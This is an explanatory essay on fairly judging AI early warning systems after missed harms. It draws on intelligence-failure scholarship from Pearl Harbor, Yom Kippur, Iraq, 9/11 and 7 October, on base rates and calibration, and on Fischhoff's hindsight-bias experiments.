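# How to judge AI early warning systems fairly when some surprises cannot be prevented

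## What early warning systems do and what counts as a surprise

An early warning system consists of people, rules and instruments that collect signs of a coming harm and alert someone who can act. Weather services run such systems for storms and floods, and intelligence agencies run them for wars and coups. Several now exist for artificial intelligence. All of these systems will sometimes give no warning before a harm, and when an AI event comes without warning, people will ask whether the system failed. Most of the vocabulary for answering that question comes from disaster management and from the study of intelligence agencies, where scholars and officials have argued over missed warnings since the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

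AI incident monitors are organizations or databases that collect reports of past harms and near-misses involving AI systems. They help with warning because a harm that has happened once on a small scale can happen again on a larger one.

In dangerous-capability evaluations, testers try to find out whether a model can currently do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone design a weapon. Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, an article for Google DeepMind, proposed that developers run these tests throughout a model's development and use the results when deciding on training and release. Shevlane conceded that the tests could still miss some risks, such as those that depend on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

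Forecasting bodies, such as expert panels and online forecasting platforms, collect and publish probabilities of future events. They might, for example, give a 5% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid before 2030. Forecasters can answer only the questions that somebody has thought to ask.

### From sign to action

A warning begins with a sign, such as a photograph, a test result, a rumour, or the absence of something expected. Signs mean little until somebody has decided what to look for. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) drew on some twenty-five years in American warning intelligence to distinguish indicators from indications. An indicator is a step that an adversary should or may take before attacking. Analysts list these steps in advance. An indication is information that such a step is under way. An AI laboratory could make the same distinction.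 Its list of indicators might include "the model breaks into a practice network without human help", and a log of a model doing so would be an indication.

Somebody then has to assess the signs. Grabo compared the collected facts to courtroom testimony, where a thick file may fail to convince the jury and a few facts may be enough. The assessment produces a judgement that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late, and somebody still has to communicate it. Grabo wrote that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that it was a warning. Proctor (2024) found three core definitions of warning in intelligence work: a mission, a form of communication and a mindset. Communication is the useful definition for judging a particular case, because an inquiry can check who told whom what. Under this definition, a warning is a claim that a harm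 may happen, made to someone who could prevent it or prepare for it. That person then decides what to do, and somebody may or may not act.

The Russian hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the body that runs the US Democratic Party, shows that a warning can fail after the analysts have done their work. Ikani (2025) traces the case in *Beyond the binary* and rates the analysis a full success but the communication a significant failure. Dutch intelligence got inside the hackers' network in 2014 and in 2015 told the US National Security Agency, which alerted the FBI that summer. In September an FBI agent rang the DNC's switchboard, hoping to brief its cybersecurity team. The DNC had no such team, so the operator put the agent through to a general help desk. An employee who took a later call wrote only a mild memo, mainly because they doubted that the caller worked for the FBI.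 A second, much stronger warning also failed to reach the party's leaders. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails.

UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, lists four linked elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. If any one of them fails, the whole system can fail. Different organisations may be responsible for different elements. Under UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All*, the World Meteorological Organization leads on detection, the International Telecommunication Union on communication, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation on preparedness. If an accurate flood forecast never reaches the village, the system has failed, but the meteorologists are hardly to blame. Responsibility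 for AI warnings is similarly divided. An outside tester may find a dangerous capability, but the company that built the model usually decides whether to release it.

### Four outcomes, base rates and calibration

Once people know what happened, they can sort each case into one of four categories. In an invented example, a monitor follows 1,000 AI model releases, and 10 lead to serious harm.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
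|---|---|---|
| The monitor warned | Hit: 9 | False alarm: 99 |
| The monitor stayed silent | Miss: 1 | Correct silence: 891 |

The base rate is how often an event happens among all the cases in which it could, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This monitor is rather good, since it caught nine out of ten harms and raised a false alarm over only one in ten harmless releases. But only 9 of its 108 warnings came true, about one in twelve, because harmless releases are so much more common than harmful ones. A monitor that never warned about anything would have been right 990 times, against 900 for this one, while missing every harm. Anyone who judges a warning system by its share of correct calls, or by how many of its alarms were false, needs to know the base rate first.

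Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecasting body gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events, about ten should occur. A single event is weak evidence of good or bad calibration, because a forecaster who gave 20% to something that then happened may have had the probability exactly right. The table has no box for a 20% probability, so someone must decide, preferably before the event, how high a probability counts as a warning.

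Some warnings counted as false alarms are really successes, because they gave people time to prevent the harm and so looked mistaken afterwards. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, reports that General Martin Herem, who had just taken command of the Estonian Defence Forces in 2018, told the head of military intelligence, "Failure is written into your job description". If intelligence warns of war and Estonia mobilises, the enemy may decide not to attack, and the warning will look wrong. If intelligence says nothing and war comes, it has obviously failed. Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and instead grades them in five steps, separately for the analysis, the communication and the willingness of decision-makers to listen. The four boxes are still the natural way to count many cases, though they are a poor way to judge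 a single case.

### What counts as a surprise

A miss may surprise nobody, because people can privately expect a harm that no one has warned of, and a harm can still surprise people who were warned. In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) define surprise as the degree to which a particular person, group or office recognises that an important event contradicts what it had assumed, judged and expected. Anyone asking whether an event was a surprise therefore has to specify to whom. They drew on six crises, from Rwanda in 1994 to the rise of Islamic State, and on more than 170 interviews, and they measure the degree of surprise along three dimensions.

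| Dimension | Partial surprise | Significant surprise | Perfect surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance: how far the event clashed with earlier beliefs | People thought it possible but unlikely | People had considered it and thought it impossible or very unlikely | Nobody had even considered it |
| Scope: which features were surprising | Some important details, though people knew of the general threat | All the most relevant details, though people knew of the general threat | The threat itself as well as the details |
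| Spread: who was surprised | Only some analysts and decision-makers | Most of them | The entire government |

The scope of a warning system depends on an old distinction in intelligence work between tactical and strategic warning. In *Strategic Warning*, Davis defines tactical warning as an effort to detect a specific threat in time to block or blunt it, and strategic warning as a broader description of dangers that helps officials decide on general preparations. Ikani and colleagues note that during the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011, most European officials already believed that unrest in one North African country could spread to another, but the timing, speed and extent of the spread still surprised them.

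Spread is easy to overlook because inquiries often refer to a whole government or "the intelligence community". Before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, only 14% of the 905 international relations scholars in a poll cited by Ikani thought it likely. Yet the EU's consulate in Crimea had reported troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers had been warning their colleagues about Russia for months. A postmortem, meaning an inquiry into what people knew, said and did before an event, would be badly misleading if it described the whole EU as surprised.

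A hypothetical AI case shows how the dimensions work together. A laboratory tests a new model's skill at cyberattacks. The model scores below the laboratory's alert threshold, the score at which closer study or extra safeguards begin, which is set lower than the level the laboratory considers dangerous. The laboratory releases the model, and three months later criminals combine it with their own hacking tools and shut down a chain of hospitals. The testers had considered this kind of misuse and rated it very unlikely, so the dissonance is significant. Everyone involved knew in general that criminals might use AI to break into networks, but they did not know the target, method or date, so the scope is also significant. The spread is only partial, because staff at an incident monitor had already logged two smaller break-ins of the same kind and the hospital attack did not surprise them.

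Ikani and colleagues deliberately leave blame out of this description. Earlier work measured surprise partly by how prepared the victim was. Ikani and colleagues object that a government can be completely surprised and still cope well, because soldiers and emergency crews can handle many kinds of crisis. Officials may also have disbelieved a clear, early warning for good reasons, such as previous false alarms from the same source or a contradictory report from a more authoritative one. To judge separately whether a surprise was excusable, they propose six performance criteria and a set of mitigating factors.

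The order also matters in practice because people who expect blame give unreliable accounts of how surprised they were. Analysts may play down their surprise because it suggests they did their job badly, while decision-makers may exaggerate theirs to explain why they did nothing. Ikani and colleagues prefer evidence from the time, such as a sudden shift of attention and resources towards the event. They do not accept a lack of policy change as evidence of surprise, because officials can foresee an event and still leave policy unchanged.

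### Four yardsticks for a warning system

After an inquiry establishes who was surprised and by what, it still needs a standard for judging whether the warning system did its job. People who study intelligence use at least four such standards.

The obvious way to judge a warning system is by its accuracy. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions since 1947. According to Riehle, it found 25 "proved correct", 3 incorrect (all about China) and 8 "not yet proved incorrect". But the reviewers admitted that they had sometimes worded their judgements loosely enough to leave a wide margin of error. Vague wording has been a problem in later exercises too. Riehle also describes a study in which Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts did remarkably well, but only 80% of the forecasts were clear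 enough to score. Abbot Smith, a CIA analyst, tried to work out a "batting average" for American estimates and concluded that it was impossible.

The same British committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950. A tally of what the committee wrote leaves out these failures because it never wrote about them. Absence of surprise is the standard that counts them, and it is probably the one most members of the public have in mind. It is also the harshest, because it requires a warning body to foresee everything important, including matters nobody asked it to watch. Critics still fault the CIA for failing to predict the end of the Soviet Union in December 1991. Its analysts reply that they had described the weakening economy, the unrest and the forces pulling the republics apart, and that nobody could have been expected to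 predict the exact date.

Sound process is a kinder measure of analysts' work and a more relevant one for deciding blame. US intelligence evaluators take a random sample of reports each year and grade them from 0 to 3 on standards such as whether the report explains its uncertainties, separates evidence from assumption and considers alternatives. Two graders score each report and agree on a mark, and a third then reviews it. The evaluators leave out accuracy, one of the official standards, because it is too hard to determine. They can therefore grade reports before anyone knows how things turned out. However, a tired grader may apply the standards mechanically, and Riehle doubts that higher grades prove the products more successful. Even so, whether a miss is excusable or culpable depends largely on process. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Ikani and colleagues cite, separates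 errors that occur despite sound work from errors that better collection and analysis could have avoided.

That leaves influence on decisions. In October 1990, a US intelligence estimate forecast that Yugoslavia would break apart, that its federal system would be gone within a year, and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. The estimate was well written and correct, but it had little effect on American policy. Influence is also very hard to trace, even for insiders. Riehle, a former counterintelligence analyst, once delivered a report and a few days later saw an operation directly in line with it, but never learned whether the two were connected.

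In the invented hospital case, these yardsticks lead to different verdicts. If the laboratory's testers worked carefully, stated their uncertainty and persuaded the company to add some safeguards before release, they pass on process and influence but fail on absence of surprise. Their accuracy is arguable, since one attack cannot show that "very unlikely" was the wrong estimate. The incident monitor's staff had written to warn the laboratory that the two earlier break-ins pointed to a larger one, but nobody replied. They were accurate and unsurprised but had no influence. An inquiry that looked only at influence would therefore praise the testers and fault the monitor, and looking only at surprise would reverse that judgment.

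## Why some surprises cannot be prevented: the study of intelligence failures

A standard of no surprises is fair only if somebody could meet it. Scholars of intelligence have debated since the 1960s whether anybody could. Some hold that even a well-run intelligence service will miss a few attacks, because evidence is unclear and leaders are stubborn. Others answer that the failures people remember had specific causes that somebody could have removed.

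### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers had been reading Japanese messages, and Washington could usually predict Japan's next diplomatic move. For years afterwards, people blamed either criminally negligent commanders in the Pacific or a plot by President Roosevelt. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked instead how a government with so many warnings could have been so unprepared.

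Wohlstetter divided what Washington knew into signals and noise. A signal is evidence that points to the danger actually coming, such as a decoded cable or a report of ship movements. Noise is whatever competes with it, including contradictory reports, mistaken reports and accurate reports about something else. The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* quotes her as writing, "There was as much noise as there were significant sounds." Some of the noise was good intelligence. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other evidence suggested Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and Japan did attack the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. Earlier alerts had come to nothing, which lowered the Americans' guard, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

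Investigators who read the files after the attack on Pearl Harbor already know the target, so they can set aside the reports about Siberia and see a clear sequence in the few about Hawaii. Officials in 1941 did not know the target and had to read those few among a large number of other reports. Psychologists have since reproduced this effect of hindsight in experiments.

Noise does not excuse everything that went wrong. According to a BBC survey of intelligence failures, a radar station in Hawaii picked up the approaching aircraft, but nobody could interpret the signs and no fighters were ready. A later congressional report sharply criticized the lack of precautions at the base. A commander can keep some fighters ready without knowing the date of an attack. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas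 Schelling called a government's surprise "a complicated, diffuse, bureaucratic thing" that includes neglect as well as responsibility so vaguely assigned that nobody acts.

Investigators have found overlooked signals after so many later attacks that the political scientist James Wirtz calls this pattern the first law of intelligence failure. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) describes this law and a second proposition, that such failures are inevitable, as a paradox. This matters for assigning blame because, if accurate signals turn up after every surprise, finding them after a particular one does not show that it was avoidable.

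### Betts's case for inevitability

The second proposition comes from *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978). Betts, an American political scientist, had worked on a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies and briefly on the staff of the National Security Council. He traced how a warning gets from the evidence to a leader and found problems at every stage.

The evidence is ambiguous because analysts may have too little of it, too much of it, or reports that contradict each other. An E-International Relations essay on Betts's theory explains that an analyst who simplifies the evidence hides the uncertainty from the policymaker, but when ambiguity is pervasive, both fall back on instinct.

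Ambiguous evidence makes careful analysts hedge. A hedged estimate may be honest, but a president learns little from it and can pick out the part that favours a policy already under way.

After a disaster, agencies adopt new procedures to fix these problems. The procedures take time and money every day, but their value becomes clear only on the rare day when an attack is coming. They soon fall out of use unless the officials who read the intelligence get some practical benefit from them.

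Betts put most of the blame on the officials who receive intelligence. In his view, the people who collect it seldom make the crucial mistakes, and analysts make them only occasionally. More often, a leader hears a correct estimate and dismisses it. Leaders are attached to their own opinions and short of time. Betts recalled that even as a junior staff member he could never read all the analyses relevant to his work. A simple rule about what to read would not have solved the problem. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, people disregarded raw warning signs because analysts had played down the danger in their finished assessments. In the Cyprus crisis the next year, American decision makers focused on the latest raw reports and neglected the finished analysis, which also contributed to a failure.

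Dismissing alarms is also sensible most of the time. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year the worriers came to him predicting war. "I denied it each time," he said. "I was only wrong twice." He was right in almost every year, but anyone who relied on him would have been unprepared for both world wars.

### Three remedies and the errors they bring

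Betts argued that each of the usual remedies for intelligence failures replaces an old error with a new one. Worst-case analysis, for example, means assuming that an adversary will do the most damaging thing the evidence allows. This reduces the risk of dismissing a real threat, but treating every threat as urgent makes it hard to tell which ones matter most, requires expensive preparations, and leads people to stop reacting. If a laboratory lowered its alert threshold until every new AI model set it off, its staff would probably start ignoring the alerts.

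Intelligence agencies sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, in the hope that somebody will say what everybody else is too polite or too certain to say. However, an appointed dissenter can lend weight to an idea that deserves none. Colleagues may also discount the argument because they know that arguing is the dissenter's job, and may then ignore a colleague who really disagrees. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, and still had one when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023.

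Reorganisation usually means bringing scattered agencies under one authority so that information reaches the people who need it. Rivalries between the agencies tend to come back inside the new structure, and merging offices removes people who might have noticed a mistake. After the 1973 war, reformers in Israel proposed an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. Betts shows that the United States had already tried an equivalent of each, and American intelligence also failed to foresee the war.

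Gregory Treverton, who once helped to manage American intelligence estimates, also points out in The American Interest that different failures call for opposite reorganisations. Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to call for more central control, so that somebody would combine the separate pieces of information. After the false estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002, the remedy seemed to be more checks and more competing opinions.

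Some failures are still inexcusable. In a later book, Betts sorted the obstacles to good intelligence into three groups, which Dujmovic (2007) describes in *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review for the CIA's journal. "Outside enemies" are foreign adversaries who hide their plans. "Inherent enemies" are the limits of human perception and the unavoidable trade-offs of the work, such as speed against accuracy. "Innocent enemies" are organisational faults like negligence, gaps in coverage and missing skills. A service can do something about negligence, so Betts's scheme allows for culpable failures, though he thinks repairing such faults brings only marginal gains.

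### Yom Kippur, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, in person on 25 September. On the night before the attack, an Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Israeli military intelligence had long considered war improbable because its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

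Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October, but no attack came in May, and the sceptics earned some trust by being right. According to Betts, who had the story from the scholar Michael Handel, the false alarm damaged the credibility of the chief of staff, David Elazar, with the intelligence officers he had challenged. When he was right in October, he could no longer persuade his colleagues.

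The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, recommended in 1974 that the government remove Elazar and the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira. It did not hold Meir or her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, directly responsible. Many Israelis thought this far too kind to the politicians, and Meir resigned within days.

### Iraq's missing weapons, 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. It stated with confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. In warning-system terms, the estimate was a false alarm, and its consequences were far graver than those of most misses.

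In this case, officials ignored warnings against being too certain. The State Department's intelligence bureau had disagreed with the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the agencies had overstated most of their key judgements or lacked the evidence for them. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that almost all the pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had been wrong.

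Treverton reports that Betts criticizes the collection of evidence more than the conclusion, which Betts considers "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available". Treverton agrees with much of this but thinks the wording was too confident. He adds that the analysts' belief should have weakened slightly with each day that United Nations inspectors found nothing.

Some invented numbers show how much the inspectors' failure to find weapons should have changed the estimate. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1) that Iraq had the weapons when the inspectors returned in November 2002. Suppose the inspectors had a 70% chance of finding nothing in any one month if the weapons existed, and were certain to find nothing if they didn't. Each month without a find then multiplies the odds by 0.7. After four months the odds are 9 × 0.7⁴, or about 2.2 to 1, so the analyst should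 be about 68% sure, which is well below 90% but far from a finding that Iraq had no weapons. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Book Review Enemies of Intelligence* (2008) similarly argues that a better estimate would have carried more caveats but could not responsibly have concluded that the weapons were absent, and probably would not have stopped the war.

The Senate committee and Betts disagree about how strong the evidence on Iraq was, and an outsider cannot easily settle that. They agree that the analysts sounded too sure. The analysts' error was partly bad luck, but overstating confidence is a fault that a careful editor can catch before anyone knows whether the judgment is right.

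### Hamas's attack, 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018 but did not consider it realistic, according to the agency's own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). The plan later became known as "Jericho Wall". According to DW's summary, the army's inquiry traced the idea to discussions within Hamas after the 2014 war in Gaza and found that the group had considered carrying it out in May 2021.

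Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, emailed an explicit warning to the intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division and other senior officers. The sergeant, whom IDA, an American defence research institute, identifies only as "V", wrote that Hamas forces had been rehearsing the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". V compared the message to the watchman's trumpet in the Book of Ezekiel.

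The army published its main inquiries in February 2025. They found the surprise and the collapse that followed more severe than those of 1973, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks into the war. The BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* adds that the wish to protect valuable sources helped keep the alert level down in the last hours before the attack. This is a clear example of one of Betts's trade-offs, because a service that acts on a secret may lose the source.

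A committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed these inquiries and reported in November 2025. It named six causes, including a mistaken picture of Hamas, poor organisational culture and the failure to deal with Jericho Wall. According to Israel National News, the committee's most damaging conclusion was that units already held high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if someone had analysed it professionally, so the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence.

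A further panel under another retired general, Roni Numa, examined how the army had handled the Jericho Wall documents. Numa blamed reliance on technology (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). His mandate covered only soldiers, not the political leadership (Ynet, *'Jericho Wall'*). In October 2026 Israel still had no state commission of inquiry because politicians could not agree on who should appoint its members (Yonatan, *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*, 2026). New reports of warnings received before the attack were still troubling the prime minister's election campaign that month (The Irish Times, *Netanyahu faces fresh scrutiny over pre-October 7th warnings*, 2026).

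Israel studied its 1973 intelligence failure intensively. Yet Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, sees the same groupthink and contempt for the enemy fifty years later, along with a faith in technology over knowledge of the other side's culture. The Center for Israel Education (2025) finds that three of the army's 2025 conclusions were already in the Agranat Commission's work: commanders underestimated the enemy, missed warning signs and were unprepared. This repetition is good evidence for Betts's claim that reforms decay. It can also support blaming the people involved, since those who had read the Agranat findings had less excuse for repeating the mistakes.

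### The case that particular failures were avoidable

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, has spent much of his career arguing that identifiable individuals were to blame for the failure of 1973. His main charge is that Zeira misled his superiors about secret listening devices that Israel had planted on Egyptian communication lines for such an emergency. He argues that Zeira declined to switch them on in the days before the war but let Elazar and Dayan believe they were working, and that the two men took the silence as reassurance. If he is right, the decisive error was one officer's giving his superiors a false idea of what evidence they had, and it had little to do with ambiguity in the evidence itself. A different officer might well have told them the truth.

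The political scientist Amy Zegart thinks blaming individuals is mostly a mistake. In *Spying Blind*, Zegart (2007) attributes the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 to the way the CIA and the FBI were organised. She counts 23 opportunities the two agencies had to disrupt the plot, all of which they missed. In January 2000 the CIA watched a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. It learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a multiple-entry visa for the United States, and it obtained his photograph, full name and passport number. It did not put him on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001, nineteen days before he helped to crash an airliner into the Pentagon. By then he had lived in the United States under his own name and taken flying lessons.

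Zegart looked for faults that people had pointed out before the attacks, because a sceptic could object that al-Mihdhar stands out only because we know what he did. Between 1991 and 2001, twelve major unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. The government carried out 35 of them, about a tenth, and took no action on 268. The recommendations addressed largely the same weaknesses that the official investigators identified after the attacks.

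The details are hard to attribute to noise. The CIA had no formal training in watch-listing terrorists and no settled procedure for it. The FBI declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, but on the day of the attacks only 6% of its staff worked on it, and new agents got more time for holiday than for counterterrorism training. A few weeks before the attacks, an internal review gave failing grades to all 56 of the bureau's US field offices. Zegart quotes Betts's remark that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures" and replies that these agencies were far from the best.

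She is just as sceptical about heroic leadership. Officials from the Clinton administration said that daily White House meetings in December 1999 had helped to prevent attacks during the millennium celebrations. But the man who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport was caught because a customs inspector, Diana Dean, happened to notice that he was fidgety as he drove off a ferry from Canada. Her agency was not on any special alert. Successes can be accidental, just as failures can, and an inquiry that studied only the White House would have wrongly credited the meetings with stopping him.

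In *Curing Analytic Pathologies*, a study for the CIA, Cooper (2005) blames the agencies' failures on analysts' ingrained habits rather than on organisational structure. Cooper, a consultant who had served on the staff of the presidential commission on Iraq, doubts that reorganisation would cure those habits.

Zegart's explanation of why nobody fixed the faults brings her closer to Betts. Organisations resist change from within, politicians gain little from reforming spy agencies, and power in Washington is so divided that reform bills stall. She calls these enduring realities, and if she is right, an FBI director who tried hard to modernise the bureau would probably have failed. Robert Mueller tried after 2001, with ample support, and by 2005 had spent $170 million on an electronic filing system that did not work. A country may be able to avoid a fault that the head of the agency practically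 cannot, so a fair inquiry has to ask who could have changed it.

### Attacks that somebody prevented

Nearly all this evidence comes from failures. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, thinks scholars of surprise attack have made much the same mistake as a doctor who studies only patients who died, and so learns little about which treatments work. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Fifteen were attempted and failed, the plotters called off nine, and 24 had unclear or disputed endings. Police, intelligence or security officers, or chance, stopped the other 128. Dahl then counted what had helped to stop these 128, often more than one thing per plot.

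| What helped to stop the plot | In the United States (89 plots) | Overseas (39 plots) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officers | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats the plotters made in public | 5 | 0 |

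In the plots Dahl studied, officials usually learned precisely what a particular group was planning, often because somebody told them. In 2006, for example, six men who planned to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop to have it copied to DVD, and a shop assistant rang the police. Officials seldom stopped a plot by "connecting the dots", or putting together pieces they already had. Analysts are usually blamed for failing to do this after an attack, but if Dahl is right, many failures happen because nobody had collected the necessary facts, and better analysis would not have helped.

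Dahl admits that studying only failed plots has the opposite defect from studying only successful ones. Groups that carried out their attacks may also have had informants in them, and the failed plots may have been easier to stop. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, Dahl wrote that none of the recently disrupted plots had involved al-Qaeda's "first team". Some plotters handed their training video to a shop assistant, so stopping them was probably not a hard test.

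The same brief contains a better comparison. In February 1993 Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. A few months later the same agencies stopped a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels, arresting the plotters while they were mixing explosives. The agencies had not reorganised in between. According to Dahl, the bombing made officers look for similar groups and made senior officials listen to what the officers found. The arrests show that agencies could stop a plot of this kind in 1993, but do not show that they could have done so before the first bombing. The judge Richard Posner, whom Treverton quotes, thinks it "almost impossible to take effective action to prevent something that hasn't occurred previously".

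Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) extends the comparison to conventional war. Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy surprised a Japanese fleet near Midway. Dahl argues that analysts had information and presented it in both cases. Admiral Chester Nimitz was willing to believe it before Midway, while the commanders of 1941 had not been receptive to warnings of a carrier attack on Hawaii. This supports Betts's emphasis on leaders but weakens his fatalism, since leaders evidently differ in how they respond to warnings. Jamie Sculerati, a retired air force colonel who reviewed the book, doubts that the military cases are easily comparable to the terrorist ones, because commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, whereas police officers need evidence that will stand up in court.

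### From "some failures" to "this failure"

Suppose that a service faces 50 serious plots in a decade and has a 95% chance of stopping each one. Its chance of stopping all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At least one disaster is therefore very likely, even though the service had a 95% chance of stopping whichever plot got through. An official who defends a particular miss by saying that no system is perfect has not explained why that plot succeeded. The enemy may have disguised it brilliantly, or someone may have left a file in a drawer.

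Even if an agency could easily have stopped one attack, it could not necessarily have stopped every attack. The change that would have let it detect that attack might have made it miss another.

To separate the two claims, an inquiry first needs to know how often the same signs had appeared without an attack following. If Hamas had rehearsed its invasion in much the same way every year, the sergeant's email was weaker evidence than it looks now, but it was much stronger if the rehearsals of 2023 were new. The inquiry should also count how many equally urgent emails from sergeants had proved mistaken, because a rule that would have caught this attack is a fair standard only if the service could have tolerated the false alarms that rule would have produced.

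Comparing people also helps. "V" reached the right conclusion before the attack, so the evidence was good enough for at least one competent reader. That counts against the defence that nobody could have known, though less so if many colleagues had the same material and honestly disagreed. V's conclusion has little bearing on Halevi, because nobody had told him about the plan. In his case, the useful question is why a document describing an invasion of Israel did not reach the head of its army, which can be answered without a theory of noise.

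Evidence that someone had identified the fault beforehand is especially valuable because it can't be a product of hindsight. Zegart's 340 recommendations are the best example. Anyone who cites them still has to show that someone had the authority and money to act on them, and that acting would not have opened an equally serious gap elsewhere.

It is hardest to establish that a correct warning would have changed the outcome. More caveats about Iraq would probably not have prevented the invasion. If the CIA had put al-Mihdhar on the watch list in January 2000, border officers might have turned him away, but al-Qaeda might then have sent someone else. Zegart accepts that nobody will ever know whether the attacks of 2001 were preventable, and Dahl says much the same about hindsight in general. But an agency can be at fault for wasting a good chance to change the outcome, even if it might have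 failed anyway, and investigators can usually tell from the files whether it had such a chance.

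## How knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

Knowing the outcome can distort an investigator's verdict in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened, which leads the investigator to misjudge the odds. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, regardless of what the decision-maker knew at the time. An investigator who knows the odds may still show outcome bias by blaming the decision-maker for a bad result.

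### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reported the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and most of the British forces suffered minor defeats. The students then gave each of four possible outcomes a probability, with the four adding up to 100%.

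Fischhoff randomly assigned students to five groups. The Before group read only the passage. Each of the four After groups read the same passage plus one sentence presenting one of the endings as what had really happened. For three of these After groups, the reported ending was false.

| Ending | Average probability in the Before group | Average in the After group that read of this ending |
|---|---|---|
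| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each group thought the passage had pointed towards the ending it had read about. Fischhoff also used passages about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients, and gave two of the four passages to a second set of students. That made 24 comparisons between an After group and its Before group. In all 24, the After group gave the ending it had read about a higher probability than the Before group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The rise for the British victory was the largest, at 23.4 points, so quoting it alone exaggerates the result.

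Learning the outcome raised the odds most for unlikely endings. The Before group gave what really happened in Atlanta a probability of 11.2%, while students who read that it had happened gave it 30.6%, a 3.5-fold increase in the odds. For a different ending to the same passage, the probability rose from 43.8% to 50.8%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3. People set up warning systems largely for unlikely disasters, so the staff of such a system should expect to be judged with a strong form of this bias when they miss one.

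The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 4.28 among students who did not know the ending, 5.78 among those who read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. Wohlstetter saw a similar effect on a larger scale in the Pearl Harbor files.

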